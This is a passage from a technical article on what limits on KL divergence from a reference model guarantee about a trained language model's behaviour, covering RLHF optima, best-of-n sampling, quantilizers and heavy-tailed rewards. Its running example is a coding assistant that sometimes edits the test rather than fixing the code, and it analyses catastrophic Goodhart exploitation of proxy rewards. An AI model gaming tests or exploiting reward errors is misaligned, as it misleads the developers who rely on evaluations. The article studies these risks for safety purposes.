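R is the closest to Q of all distributions with P's outcome frequencies, because they all have the same outcome-level divergence from Q and only R adds no remainder. The outcome-level divergence is therefore the smallest text-level divergence from Q that could have produced the observed outcome frequencies. Outcome frequencies alone can't give a tighter bound, because R always attains this one.

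### Reweighting by a reward

One common training objective has an optimum for which a natural partition is exact. In RLHF, with r(y) as the reward for text y and β as the weight of the KL penalty, developers maximize the average reward minus β · D(P||Q). The optimum is an *exponential reweighting* of Q:

> P*(y) = Q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute P* into the definition of the divergence. For any P,

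> average reward − β · D(P||Q) = β ln Z − β · D(P||P*)

and the right side is largest when P = P*. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the same solution for the version of the problem where developers set a hard limit on the divergence.

The likelihood ratio exp(r(y)/β)/Z depends on the text only through its reward, so the bound is exact when texts are grouped by reward value. Suppose the rewards are the scores from the previous section (1 for a correct fix, ½ for a partial fix, 0 otherwise) and β is 0.5. The optimum raises correct fixes from 50% to 78% and lowers partial fixes from 30% to 17%, questions from 15% to 3.2% and edits to the test from 5% to 1.1%. The divergence is 0.192 nats whether it is computed over texts, the four outcomes or the three reward values. Merging questions and edits doesn't change it because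 they have the same reward. Adding partial fixes to that group leaves a pass-or-fail count of correct fixes and lowers the divergence to 0.172 nats.

An evaluator's outcomes are usually not the reward values. If a reward model scores terse correct fixes above chatty ones, the optimum shifts probability toward the terse ones, and counting correct fixes no longer captures the whole change. Because Z depends on the prompt, the same reward generally gives different likelihood ratios on an easy prompt and a hard one, so the partition by reward is exact for each prompt separately but not after pooling prompts. Actual training also only approximates the optimum, and it can change the wording among equally rewarded replies, which adds to the remainder.

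A simpler way to use a reward is to sample replies from Q until one's reward reaches a threshold. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rewind-and-repeat". If a reply from Q passes with probability w, every passing text has the likelihood ratio 1/w and every failing text has the ratio 0. The bound from the two cells "passes" and "fails" is therefore exact however long the texts are, and the divergence is ln(1/w). If one reply in sixteen passes, the divergence is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Beirami and colleagues also show how to estimate this divergence without log-probabilities. If the first success comes on attempt M, the sum 1 + ½ + … + 1/(M−1) has an expected value of exactly ln(1/w). A first success on the fifth attempt gives an estimate of 2.08 nats.

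### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n replies from Q and keeps the one with the highest reward. It changes the distribution over replies without any training, and the new distribution's divergence from Q has a simple formula when no two replies can tie on reward.

Give each reply a percentile u between 0 and 1, the probability that another reply from Q has a reward no higher than its own. If rewards vary continuously, so that two draws never tie, u is uniformly distributed under Q. A reply lands in the bottom 30% with probability .30, for example. The best of n replies falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density at u is the derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹, and the density under Q is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, which depends only on the reward, so the partition by reward is exact. The divergence is

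> D = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln u du

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, so

> D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. The formula depends only on the number of draws, not on the model or the reward. The divergence in the other direction, D(Q||P), is n − 1 − ln n, which Mroueh lists with results for several other divergences. For n = 16 it is 12.2 nats, which is much larger because Q often produces low-ranked replies that the selection almost never keeps.

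Several well-known papers used ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence between a best-of-n model and its reference model. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound when outputs are discrete, as texts are.

The data-processing inequality explains why. We can sort the possible texts by reward and lay them end to end on the line from 0 to 1, giving each text an interval as long as its probability under Q. Drawing a reply from Q is then the same as picking a random point and returning the text whose interval contains it. Best-of-n picks n random points and returns the text at the highest one. The formula gives the divergence between the distributions over points. Replacing each point with its text groups the points into intervals, which cannot increase the divergence. For n of 2 or more, the ratio n uⁿ⁻¹ varies within each interval, so the grouping always loses some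 divergence. Mroueh proves the bound in a similar way, using exponential random variables in place of percentiles. Beirami and colleagues prove it directly, one text at a time.

Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 2, the formula gives 0.193 nats and the true divergence is 0.131. For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 and the true divergence is 0.693, which is ln 2 to three decimal places. The true divergence can never exceed ln 2, because selection can at most return the better output every time. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and grows without limit, so the gap does too.

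Beirami and colleagues also show that if no two texts have the same reward, the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent replies from Q are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the gap for n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is inaccurate when Q often writes the highest-reward reply. If Q gives that reply probability ε, the divergence can never exceed ln(1/ε), so the formula is much too high once n is much larger than 1/ε. In their tests on Gemma 9B IT, a small open model from Google, the formula was already loose at about 20 draws for prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

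Long replies hardly ever repeat, but the formula can still fail for them if the grader is coarse. Suppose a test suite passes half of Q's programs, and the developer picks at random among the tied ones. Given the verdict, the chosen program has the same distribution as under Q, so the partition into pass and fail is still exact. But the divergence is 0.693 nats for n = 16, as in the two-output example, even if no program ever appears twice. Mroueh covers such cases with a weaker assumption than unique rewards, that a single random rule can turn rewards back into texts for both the reference model and the best-of-n model. If the developer instead breaks ties in favor of shorter programs, no such rule exists and the partition by verdict is no longer exact.

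Researchers often plot the reward or win rate a method achieves against its divergence from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves based on the formula overstate the divergence of best-of-n, so its true tradeoff is at least as good as reported.

### Long texts and a few outcomes

The outcome-level divergence has a ceiling that depends only on the reference model. Since P(c) is at most 1, the ratio P(c)/Q(c) is at most 1/Q(c). If q is the smallest probability that Q gives to any cell, then no cell's log ratio can exceed ln(1/q), and neither can their average:

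> outcome-level divergence ≤ ln(1/q)

For two cells with probability one half each, this cap is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The coding assistant's smallest cell is D, with probability .05, so the cap is ln 20, or 3.00 nats. A changed model that always edited the test would reach this cap.

The token-level divergence has no such cap, and changes of wording add up over the length of a text. Suppose the coding assistant's replies contained several independent choices between a terse and a chatty phrase, each with the same probabilities as before. Each choice adds 0.368 nats to the token-level divergence and nothing to the outcome-level one:

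| Choices of wording | Token-level | Outcome-level | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.266 | 42% |
| 10 | 3.95 | 0.266 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 37.1 | 0.266 | 0.7% |

With ten or more choices, the token-level divergence exceeds the 3.00-nat cap, so every possible distribution over the four outcomes satisfies the inequality. A developer who knows only that the token-level divergence is 37.1 nats cannot rule out that the model edits the test every time.

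A change of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and two equally likely outcomes can show at most 7% of that total. The maximum grows slowly with the number of outcomes. It is ln k for k equally likely outcomes, so an evaluator would need about 22,000 of them to raise it to 10 nats.

This looseness arises because texts have many features that a small set of outcomes ignores. Rewind-and-repeat avoids it even for very long texts, because it does not change the relative probabilities of accepted texts. If the accepted cell is also the smallest one, rewind-and-repeat reaches the cap of ln(1/q) exactly. The bound becomes loose only if the model's wording changes, though a longer text leaves more room for such changes.

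### Strong data-processing inequalities

Since grouping usually loses some divergence, one might hope to guarantee a minimum loss. *Strong data-processing inequalities* do this for some maps. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey them. They define the *contraction coefficient* of a map, here written η, as the largest possible ratio of the divergence after the map to the divergence before it. One version keeps Q fixed and considers every P with a finite, non-zero divergence from it, and another lets Q vary too. If η is below 1, then

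> outcome-level divergence ≤ η × token-level divergence

which is a real improvement on the ordinary inequality.

A fixed outcome map has η = 1 if at least two of its cells have positive probability under Q. The bound is exact for any P that changes the cell probabilities but divides each cell in the same proportions as Q, so the ratio is 1 for that P and no smaller coefficient can be valid.

If some cell holds two texts that Q can produce, the ratio can take any value from 0 to 1. A P that differs from Q only in its cell probabilities gives a ratio of 1. If probability then gradually shifts from one of the two texts to the other while the cell probabilities stay fixed, the remainder grows from zero and the ratio falls continuously. If the cell probabilities then gradually return to those of Q while the shift within the cell is kept, the outcome-level divergence shrinks to zero but the remainder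 stays positive. The ratio therefore falls continuously to 0, having passed through every value in between.

The coding assistant shows the same range. At its actual outcome frequencies, an even split of wordings gives a ratio of 1, a split of 85 to 15 gives about one half, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.42. If its outcome frequencies matched Q's and only the wording differed, the ratio would be 0. A ratio measured for one pair of models therefore can't be used to estimate the ratio for another pair, even if the reference model and the grader are the same.

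Guaranteeing a minimum loss for deterministic groupings requires more information about the models. Sason (2019), in *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications*, bounds the loss using the chi-squared divergence and the range of the likelihood ratio. For the KL divergence, the loss is at least the drop in chi-squared divergence divided by twice the largest likelihood ratio of any text. In the coding example, grouping lowers the chi-squared divergence from 2.116 to 0.900 and the largest ratio is 9, so the loss is at least 1.216/18 = 0.068 nats. The actual loss is 0.368 nats. The bound is unlikely to help in practice for long texts, because the largest ratio can be extremely high and finding it requires searching all texts.

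Noisy graders are different, because a random error can make η smaller than 1. For a fixed Q and finitely many texts and verdicts, Polyanskiy and Wu use a graph with a line from each text that Q can produce to each verdict it might receive. They show that η is below 1 exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that one can get from any point to any other along the lines. A deterministic map gives each text only one line, so each cell forms a separate piece and the graph is not connected. The graph is also not connected for the grader from the previous section, who records half of the edits to the test as correct fixes. That grader always recognizes partial fixes and questions, so two models that differ only in how often they produce these are as easy to tell apart from the verdicts as from the texts.

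If a pass-or-fail grader reverses each verdict with probability δ, the coefficient is (1 − 2δ)². An error rate of 10% gives 0.64, 25% gives 0.25, and 50% gives zero because the verdicts are then coin flips. Suppose the coding assistant's evaluator classifies each output only as an edit or a non-edit. Without errors, the outcome-level divergence is 0.225 nats. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the edit rates appear to be 30% for P and 14% for Q, and the divergence is 0.085 nats, below the upper bound of 0.64 × 0.225 = 0.144.

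For graders with less regular errors, Polyanskiy and Wu cite a general bound. The coefficient for any f-divergence is at most the largest total variation distance between the verdict distributions of any two texts. If a grader's chance of passing a text is always between .2 and .9, the coefficient is at most .7. The bound gives no improvement if the grader is certain to pass one text and certain to fail another.

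*Application of information-percolation method to reconstruction problems on graphs* (2018) covers the case where each verdict comes with its own error rate, chosen independently of the text. The divergence is then multiplied by at most the average of (1 − 2δ)². If half of the verdicts have an error rate of 10% and half have 40%, this factor is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. It would be 0.25 if every verdict had the average error rate of 25%, so knowing which verdicts are more reliable preserves more of the difference between the models.

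An evaluator who knows the error rate can also divide the observed divergence by the coefficient to get a lower bound on the divergence between the error-free outcomes. With 10% errors and an observed divergence of 0.085 nats, that bound is 0.085/0.64 = 0.13 nats. The divergence between the texts is therefore also at least 0.13 nats.

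## What a limit on token-level divergence guarantees about one outcome

Developers who limit a model's divergence from its reference are often worried about one particular outcome, such as an edit to the test. To see how much protection the limit gives, divide the texts into two cells, those where an event A happens and those where it doesn't. Let q be the probability of A under Q, p its probability under P, and D an upper limit on the token-level divergence. The data-processing inequality then requires

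> p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ D

The left side is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction. The values of p that satisfy the inequality therefore form an interval around q, and its upper end is the highest probability P can give to A. No tighter bound follows from q and D alone, because a model that keeps Q's relative probabilities within each cell can reach the upper end.

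In the coding assistant example, Q edits the test 5% of the time (q = 0.05) and D is 0.634 nats, so P could edit it at most about 43% of the time. P actually does so 25% of the time, because much of the divergence comes from differences in wording and in the probabilities of the other outcomes. The same limit guarantees almost nothing about common outcomes. Q writes a correct fix half of the time, and with a divergence of 0.634 nats, P could do so anywhere from 1% to 99% of the time.

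The table gives the highest probability that P can assign to an event for several limits:

| Limit D (nats) | 5% under Q | 1% under Q | One in a million under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 56% | 36% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a simpler bound that shows where these numbers come from. The terms p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) are never below −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − q) is never negative, so

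> p ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

This gives 44% for the edits to the test, and 12% and 77% for the one-in-a-million event at 1 and 10 nats. The bound is loose for very small limits, since it still allows 5% for the one-in-a-million event when D is zero. But it depends on an event's rarity only through the logarithm of the event's probability. Making the event a thousand times rarer, one in a billion, lowers the exact cap at 1 nat only from 9.5% to 5.9%.

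Testing the reference model and limiting divergence from it may not be enough to keep an event rare. Suppose a tester samples 10,000 replies from the reference model Q and never sees the event. The tester can be 95% confident that q, the event's probability under Q, is below about 0.03%. With a divergence limit of 1 nat, P could still produce the event in 18% of its replies.

The inequality also gives the smallest divergence that a given change requires. Raising an outcome's probability from 1% to 99% requires at least .98 ln 99, or 4.5 nats, which averages only 0.0045 nats per token in a reply of 1,000 tokens. Doubling the probability from 1% to 2% requires at least 0.004 nats. Eliminating the outcome requires at least 0.01 nats, because D(P||Q) rises little when P stops producing a rare outcome. A small limit therefore does little to preserve a rare but valuable behaviour, such as an occasional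 warning to the user.

These bounds also hold for averages over prompts and for scores between 0 and 1. If a harm score averages 0.01 under Q and the divergence is at most 0.1 nats, the average under P is at most 0.081, the same limit as for an event with probability 1% under Q. However, a limit on the average divergence constrains individual prompts only weakly. An average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 prompts allows 10 nats on one prompt and none on the others. On that prompt, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under Q could have a probability as high as 76% under P.

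### Limiting the largest likelihood ratio

A limit on the KL divergence allows large increases for rare events because it is an average, and a rare event can become much more likely while still happening in only a small share of replies. A limit on the largest likelihood ratio works differently. If P(y) ≤ M · Q(y) for every text y, then adding up over the texts in A gives

> P(A) ≤ M · Q(A)

for every event A. This is the same as limiting the Rényi divergence of infinite order to ln M.

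Best-of-n sampling has such a limit with M = n. The selected reply can be in A only if at least one of the n draws is, which has probability at most nq. This holds for any reward and any way of breaking ties. Best-of-16 can therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 16 in a million. The formula for its KL divergence gives 1.84 nats, which alone does not rule out a probability of 16.5%, about 10,000 times higher.

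Rényi divergences of intermediate order give intermediate guarantees. For order 2, the data-processing inequality implies that P(A) is at most the square root of q · exp(D₂), where D₂ is the divergence. Mroueh lists an upper bound on the Rényi divergence of best-of-n for every order, and the bound tends to ln n as the order grows. For best-of-16 and a one-in-a-million event:

| Divergence | Upper bound (nats) | Highest probability of the event |
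|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.84 | 16.5% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 2.11 | 0.29% |
| Rényi, infinite order | 2.77 | 0.0016% |

A ratio limit is most useful for rare events. The coding assistant's largest ratio is 9, which would allow it to edit the test up to 45% of the time, slightly more than the KL divergence allows.

A limit on the ratio of a reply's probability after training to its probability before is also harder to establish for a trained model than for a sampling procedure. Even if training never raises any token's probability by more than a factor of 1.01, the ratio for a reply of 1,000 tokens can reach 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The exact optimum of KL-penalized training does limit the ratio when the reward is bounded. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is the weight on the KL penalty, no ratio exceeds exp(1/β), which is 7.4 for β = 0.5 but about 490 million for β = 0.05. Actual training may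 not reach this optimum, so the developer would still have to check the trained model's ratios.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision-maker called a *quantilizer*, which relies on a ratio limit for safety. It ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions people would be likely to take. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution if it picks from the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%.

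Picking from the top fraction w multiplies the probability of each selected action by 1/w and reduces the others to zero. (With language-model replies as actions and no ties, this is rewind-and-repeat with a pass rate of w.) No action becomes more than 1/w times as likely, so the expected value of any non-negative cost rises by at most a factor of 1/w. This holds even for a cost that nobody thought to include in the utility function.

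Quantilizers are also optimal for this guarantee, which requires the expected cost to stay within 1/w times the base cost for every non-negative cost function. For any given action, one of these functions assigns a cost to that action alone, so no action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/w. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under this limit by raising the probabilities of the actions with the highest expected utility by the full factor until the probabilities add up to one. A developer who can bound the size of the damage, or who knows which actions are harmful, can do better.

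The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If people cause a disaster once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of their actions could cause one once in a hundred. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because the factors multiply. If a system makes 100 decisions, each from the top half of the options, a particular sequence of decisions can become 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely. There is then no useful limit on harm that depends on the whole sequence, such as a harmful program assembled one line at a time. Applying the quantilizer once to complete plans restores the limit but requires ranking those plans.

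### From events to average reward

In RLHF, developers usually want to know how far a given divergence can raise the average reward. The identity for KL-penalized training in the previous section answers this. It shows that for every P and every β, the average reward minus β · D(P||Q) is at most β ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under Q. With μ as the average reward under Q, this becomes

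> average reward under P − μ ≤ β · D(P||Q) + β ln [average under Q of exp((r − μ)/β)]

How large the last term is depends on how often Q produces very high rewards. Mroueh assumes that the reward is *sub-Gaussian* under Q, meaning that the average of exp(λ(r − μ)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The last term is then at most σ²/(2β). Choosing the β that makes the right side smallest gives

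> average reward under P − μ ≤ σ √(2 D(P||Q))

A divergence of 2 nats can therefore raise the average reward by at most two standard deviations, and a divergence of 8 nats by at most four. For normally distributed rewards, exponential reweighting reaches the bound. Best-of-16 comes close, with a gain of 1.77 standard deviations where the bound is 1.92.

Researchers had observed that reward tends to grow with the square root of the divergence, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm cannot exceed this bound, because the bound depends only on the reward's distribution under the reference model. If the reward's upper tail is somewhat thicker (sub-gamma), the bound gains an extra term proportional to D(P||Q).

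For a score between 0 and 1, σ can be set to ½, so the average can rise by at most √(D/2). This bound is looser than the two-cell bound when the average starts near zero. With a limit of 0.01 nats, it allows the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 7%, whereas the two-cell bound allows 0.16%.

The reward in these bounds is whatever the developer optimizes, usually a *proxy* such as a model trained to predict human ratings. Mroueh also bounds the gain in the reward that people actually want. If the proxy is never off by more than ε on any reply, the true gain from best-of-n exceeds the proxy gain by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the original model and its best-of-n version. The same argument shows that the true gain falls short of the proxy gain by at most this amount, which is about 1.56ε for n = 16. This assumption is demanding, because a single badly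 misjudged reply makes ε large.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The square-root bound fails if extreme rewards are too common under Q. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under Q and has a finite average, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some P has an average reward above that level and a KL divergence from Q below that limit.

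Their construction raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These rewards all exceed t, so they contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is roughly (c/t) ln(1/Q(r > t)), and with a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For example, suppose the reward is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under Q, which makes its average 1.5. With c = 10:

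| Threshold t | Q's probability of exceeding it | P's probability of exceeding it | Average reward under P | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 16.5 | 0.00003 |

If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats, however high the threshold. The divergences in the table equal the token-level divergences because the likelihood ratio is constant on each side of the threshold.

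These examples have very large likelihood ratios, so a limit on the ratio would rule them out. If the reward is non-negative, a limit of M keeps the new average reward to at most M times the original, however heavy the tail. In this example, best-of-16 could raise the average to at most 24, but raises it to only about 3.4.

Suppose the proxy is the sum of a reply's true quality and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the quality is not, a model can get a huge proxy reward from a few replies with extreme errors, while its divergence from Q approaches zero and its true quality is no better than Q's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the law depends on the tail of the gap between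 the goal and the measure, and that optimizing the measure can harm the goal when this tail is long.

Light tails alone do not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality is unbounded, quality and error both have light tails, and the two are independent. Independence is probably the least realistic of these conditions. Suppose, for example, that mediocre replies have noisy scores and all other replies have exact ones. If the noise varies more than quality does, almost all of the highest-scoring replies are mediocre, even though the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality.

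Kwa and colleagues tested whether rewards are heavy-tailed in two small open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards looked approximately normal in most tests, but Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling rated highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A model that used it in 1% of replies would raise its average reward by about 0.02 points and diverge from Llama by 13 nats.

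This is fairly reassuring about these two reward models, but they are small, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Strictly speaking, no reward on texts of limited length can be heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many such texts, so the relevant question is whether the tail looks heavy over the range that training can reach.

The theorem also shows only that bad low-divergence models exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it probably would in one common setup, where the developer adjusts the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Once a model has found replies with extreme errors, it can gain more by making the errors larger than by using its limited divergence to improve quality. A bounded reward prevents the catastrophe but can introduce other errors. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to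 avoid a loss ten times larger than the cap.

### Outcomes far from the text

Many outcomes that people care about happen after the model has finished writing. A reply may contain code, which changes a database, which determines what a customer receives. If each step handles a given input the same way whichever model produced it, the divergence between the two models cannot grow at any step from the text to the database to the customer.

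The data-processing inequality gives a theorem about optimization, the process of pushing the world towards a small set of states. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box, and someone tilts and shakes the box so that it is equally likely to be in any of 4. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is ln 4 nats, or two bits, one for each halving of the possibilities. Measured this way, an optimizer can apply no more bits to a distant part of the world than to its own outputs. For the divergence at an intermediate stage to limit later effects in the same way, that stage has to include every route by which the output affects what comes later. If the stage is a log of database commands and the model can also send emails, two models can have identical logs and very different effects on customers.

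Suppose someone plays a video game for an hour, and their key presses and releases amount to 10,000 binary inputs per second, or 36 million bits in total. If the reference is a player who presses keys completely at random, the theorem implies that even perfect play cannot guarantee an event, such as every character falling over at once, unless random play would cause it with probability at least 2^(−36,000,000).

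One objection is that the result depends entirely on the choice of reference. A player who has left the keyboard presses nothing, rather than random keys. Measured from that reference, a single keystroke has infinite divergence, so the theorem sets no limit on the outcome. With the random player as the reference, the conclusion hardly needs a theorem, since every sequence of inputs already had a probability of 2 to the power of −36,000,000. The usual reply, that the theorem holds for any reference and the user can choose one, is true but doesn't show that a useful choice exists.

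The same difficulty arises in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several proposals, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's. His measures optimization by how unlikely a result at least as good would have been by default. One commenter responds that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure can reflect this only if someone has already worked out how likely a taco is in each place.

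The objection is weaker for language models, because the reference is an actual model that can be sampled and assigns a definite probability to every text. But developers still have to choose the reference, and they can undermine a limit by replacing it after each round of training. If each round may move the model by at most 0.1 nats from the previous version, an outcome that starts at a probability of 1% can rise to 8%, 23%, 43% and 65% over four rounds. The divergence from the original model is then at least 2.35 nats, although the four limits add up to only 0.4.

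The theorem compares the probabilities of events and does not measure how large their consequences are. This answers another objection, that someone could send a server a short program that develops into an AI that reshapes the world. A small amount of optimization at the keyboard would then seem to have produced a vast amount elsewhere. But the reference might also have written the program by chance, and the distant result is at least as likely under the reference as the program itself.

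A limit of 1 nat does little to prevent P from writing such a program. Suppose the program is 200 tokens long and Q would write it with probability e⁻³⁰⁰, an average of 1.5 nats per token. P could still write it in about one reply in 300. A limit on the likelihood ratio, even one as high as a million, would keep the program's probability negligible.

Defenders of the theorem add that choosing what a powerful process does takes more divergence than just starting it. If Q is equally likely to write any of 1,000 versions of the program, each with a different goal, then always writing one particular version takes ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, more divergence than always writing some version. This limits how precisely a model can steer the world. But it does little to prevent harm if most of the versions would be harmful, because the model can then do harm without favoring a particular version.

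## How the choice of partition changes the measured divergence

A bound on a single event divides all texts into two cells, the event and everything else. An evaluator who measures a divergence can partition the texts in many other ways, and the result for the same two models depends on the partition. For the coding assistant, separating edits to the test from all other replies gives a divergence of 0.225 nats, using the four outcomes as cells gives 0.266 nats, and separating correct fixes from all other replies gives exactly zero.

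### Splitting and crossing partitions

One partition is a *refinement* of another if it can be formed by splitting some of the other's cells. The four outcomes refine the division into edits and non-edits, because they split the non-edits into correct fixes, partial fixes and questions. Refining a partition never lowers the outcome-level divergence. This follows from applying the data-processing inequality to the cells of the finer partition instead of the texts, since the coarser partition groups those cells.

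By the chain rule, splitting a cell c increases the divergence by P(c) times the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the new pieces, given that the reply is in c. P's non-edits are 67% correct fixes, 27% partial fixes and 7% questions, and Q's are 53%, 32% and 16%. The divergence between these distributions is 0.055 nats. P produces a non-edit 75% of the time, so the split adds 0.041 nats, raising the total from 0.225 to 0.266.

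When neither partition refines the other, either can give the larger divergence. Sorting the coding assistant's replies into terse and chatty gives 0.368 nats, more than the 0.266 nats from the four outcomes. But if P had kept Q's wording and changed only its outcomes, the wording partition would give zero and the outcome partition would still give 0.266 nats.

An evaluator can also cross two partitions, with one cell for each combination. The crossed partition refines both, so its divergence is at least as high as under either one alone, and it can be much higher. Suppose Q is right half of the time and sounds confident half of the time, independently of whether it is right. P is also right half of the time, but it sounds confident exactly when it is wrong. The divergence is zero when outputs are grouped by correctness or confidence alone, but ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when they are grouped by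 both.

### The full divergence as a limit

If texts have a maximum length, the partition that gives each text its own cell is finite, and its divergence is the token-level divergence. With infinitely many texts, or with continuous rewards, every finite partition may fall short of the full divergence. Gilardoni (2009) proves in *On a Gel'fand-Yaglom-Peres theorem for f-divergences* that, for every f-divergence, finite partitions still come arbitrarily close to the full value. The full divergence is therefore the *supremum*, or least upper bound, of the divergences over all finite partitions.

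Gilardoni puts the texts with extremely low likelihood ratios in one cell and those with extremely high ratios in another. If the full divergence is finite, he can set the cutoffs so that this grouping loses very little of it. He then divides the remaining range of ratios into narrow intervals and makes a cell for each. The ratio is nearly constant within each of these cells, so the condition for equality nearly holds. If the full divergence is infinite, a similar construction gives partitions with divergences as large as desired.

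Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, reports a computer-checked proof that discrete f-divergences approximate continuous ones, a result he needed for a library of privacy guarantees. The library requires f to be non-negative. This does not limit which divergences it covers, because adding a multiple of x − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, as Gilardoni notes. For example, x ln x is negative between 0 and 1, but it can be replaced by x ln x − x + 1, which is never negative.

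For the KL divergence, the cells do not need to be very narrow. If the largest likelihood ratio in a cell is eʷ times the smallest, the divergence inside the cell is at most w²/8 nats. Let L be the log of P(y|c)/Q(y|c), which varies by at most w within the cell. The average of exp(−L) under P(·|c) is 1. By the sub-Gaussian bound from the previous section, with σ = w/2, this average is at most exp(w²/8 − average of L). So the average of L, which is the divergence inside the cell, is at most w²/8.

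Grouping texts into cells within which the ratio varies by at most a factor of two therefore lowers the measured divergence by at most 0.06 nats in total. If every text's ratio is between a thousandth and a thousand, twenty such cells are enough to cover all the texts, however many there are.

### Best-of-16 under different partitions

Best-of-16 sampling shows how much the number can vary for a single changed model. When no two replies tie on reward, its divergence from Q is 1.84 nats, and P gives the top fraction w of Q's replies a probability of 1 − (1 − w)¹⁶. The table cuts the replies into two cells at different points:

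| Upper cell | Probability under Q | Probability under P | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 99.998% | 0.69 |
| Top 15% | 15% | 93% | 1.50 |
| Top sixteenth | 6.25% | 64% | 1.16 |
| Top hundredth | 1% | 15% | 0.27 |

With a cut at the median, P's replies almost always fall in the upper cell, so the divergence is close to its cap of ln 2, but it does not measure how far into the top half the selected replies are. If the cut is at the top hundredth, the upper cell has a likelihood ratio of nearly 15 but contains only 15% of P's replies. The best single cut, at about the top 15%, retains 82% of the full divergence.

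A partition with more cells does not always give a larger divergence. Cutting at both the median and the top sixteenth makes three cells and gives 1.43 nats, which is less than the two-cell partition with a single cut at 15% gives. Ten equal cells give 1.73 nats, and a hundred give 1.834 out of a total of 1.835 nats.

A divergence is therefore hard to interpret without its partition. The cut at the top hundredth gives 0.27 nats for best-of-16, and the four outcomes give 0.27 nats for the coding assistant, but the full divergences are 1.84 and 0.63 nats. A reader given only "0.27 nats" knows that the full divergence is at least that large, but not how much larger it is, if at all. Comparing two changed models requires using the same partition for both, and the model with the larger divergence under one partition may have the smaller divergence under another.

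### Cells drawn by likelihood ratio

For a fixed number of cells, the partition with the highest divergence groups texts by intervals of the likelihood ratio. This result comes from research on networks of sensors that can each send only a short message, in particular *Extremal properties of likelihood-ratio quantizers* (Tsitsiklis, 1989).

We can use tangent lines to show why intervals are enough. Let f be the convex function that defines the divergence (x ln x for KL). A cell c with overall ratio r contributes Q(c) · f(r) to the outcome-level divergence. For each cell, we draw the tangent to f at r and assign each text in the cell the tangent's height at that text's ratio. Because tangents are straight lines, the average of these heights under Q equals the outcome-level divergence.

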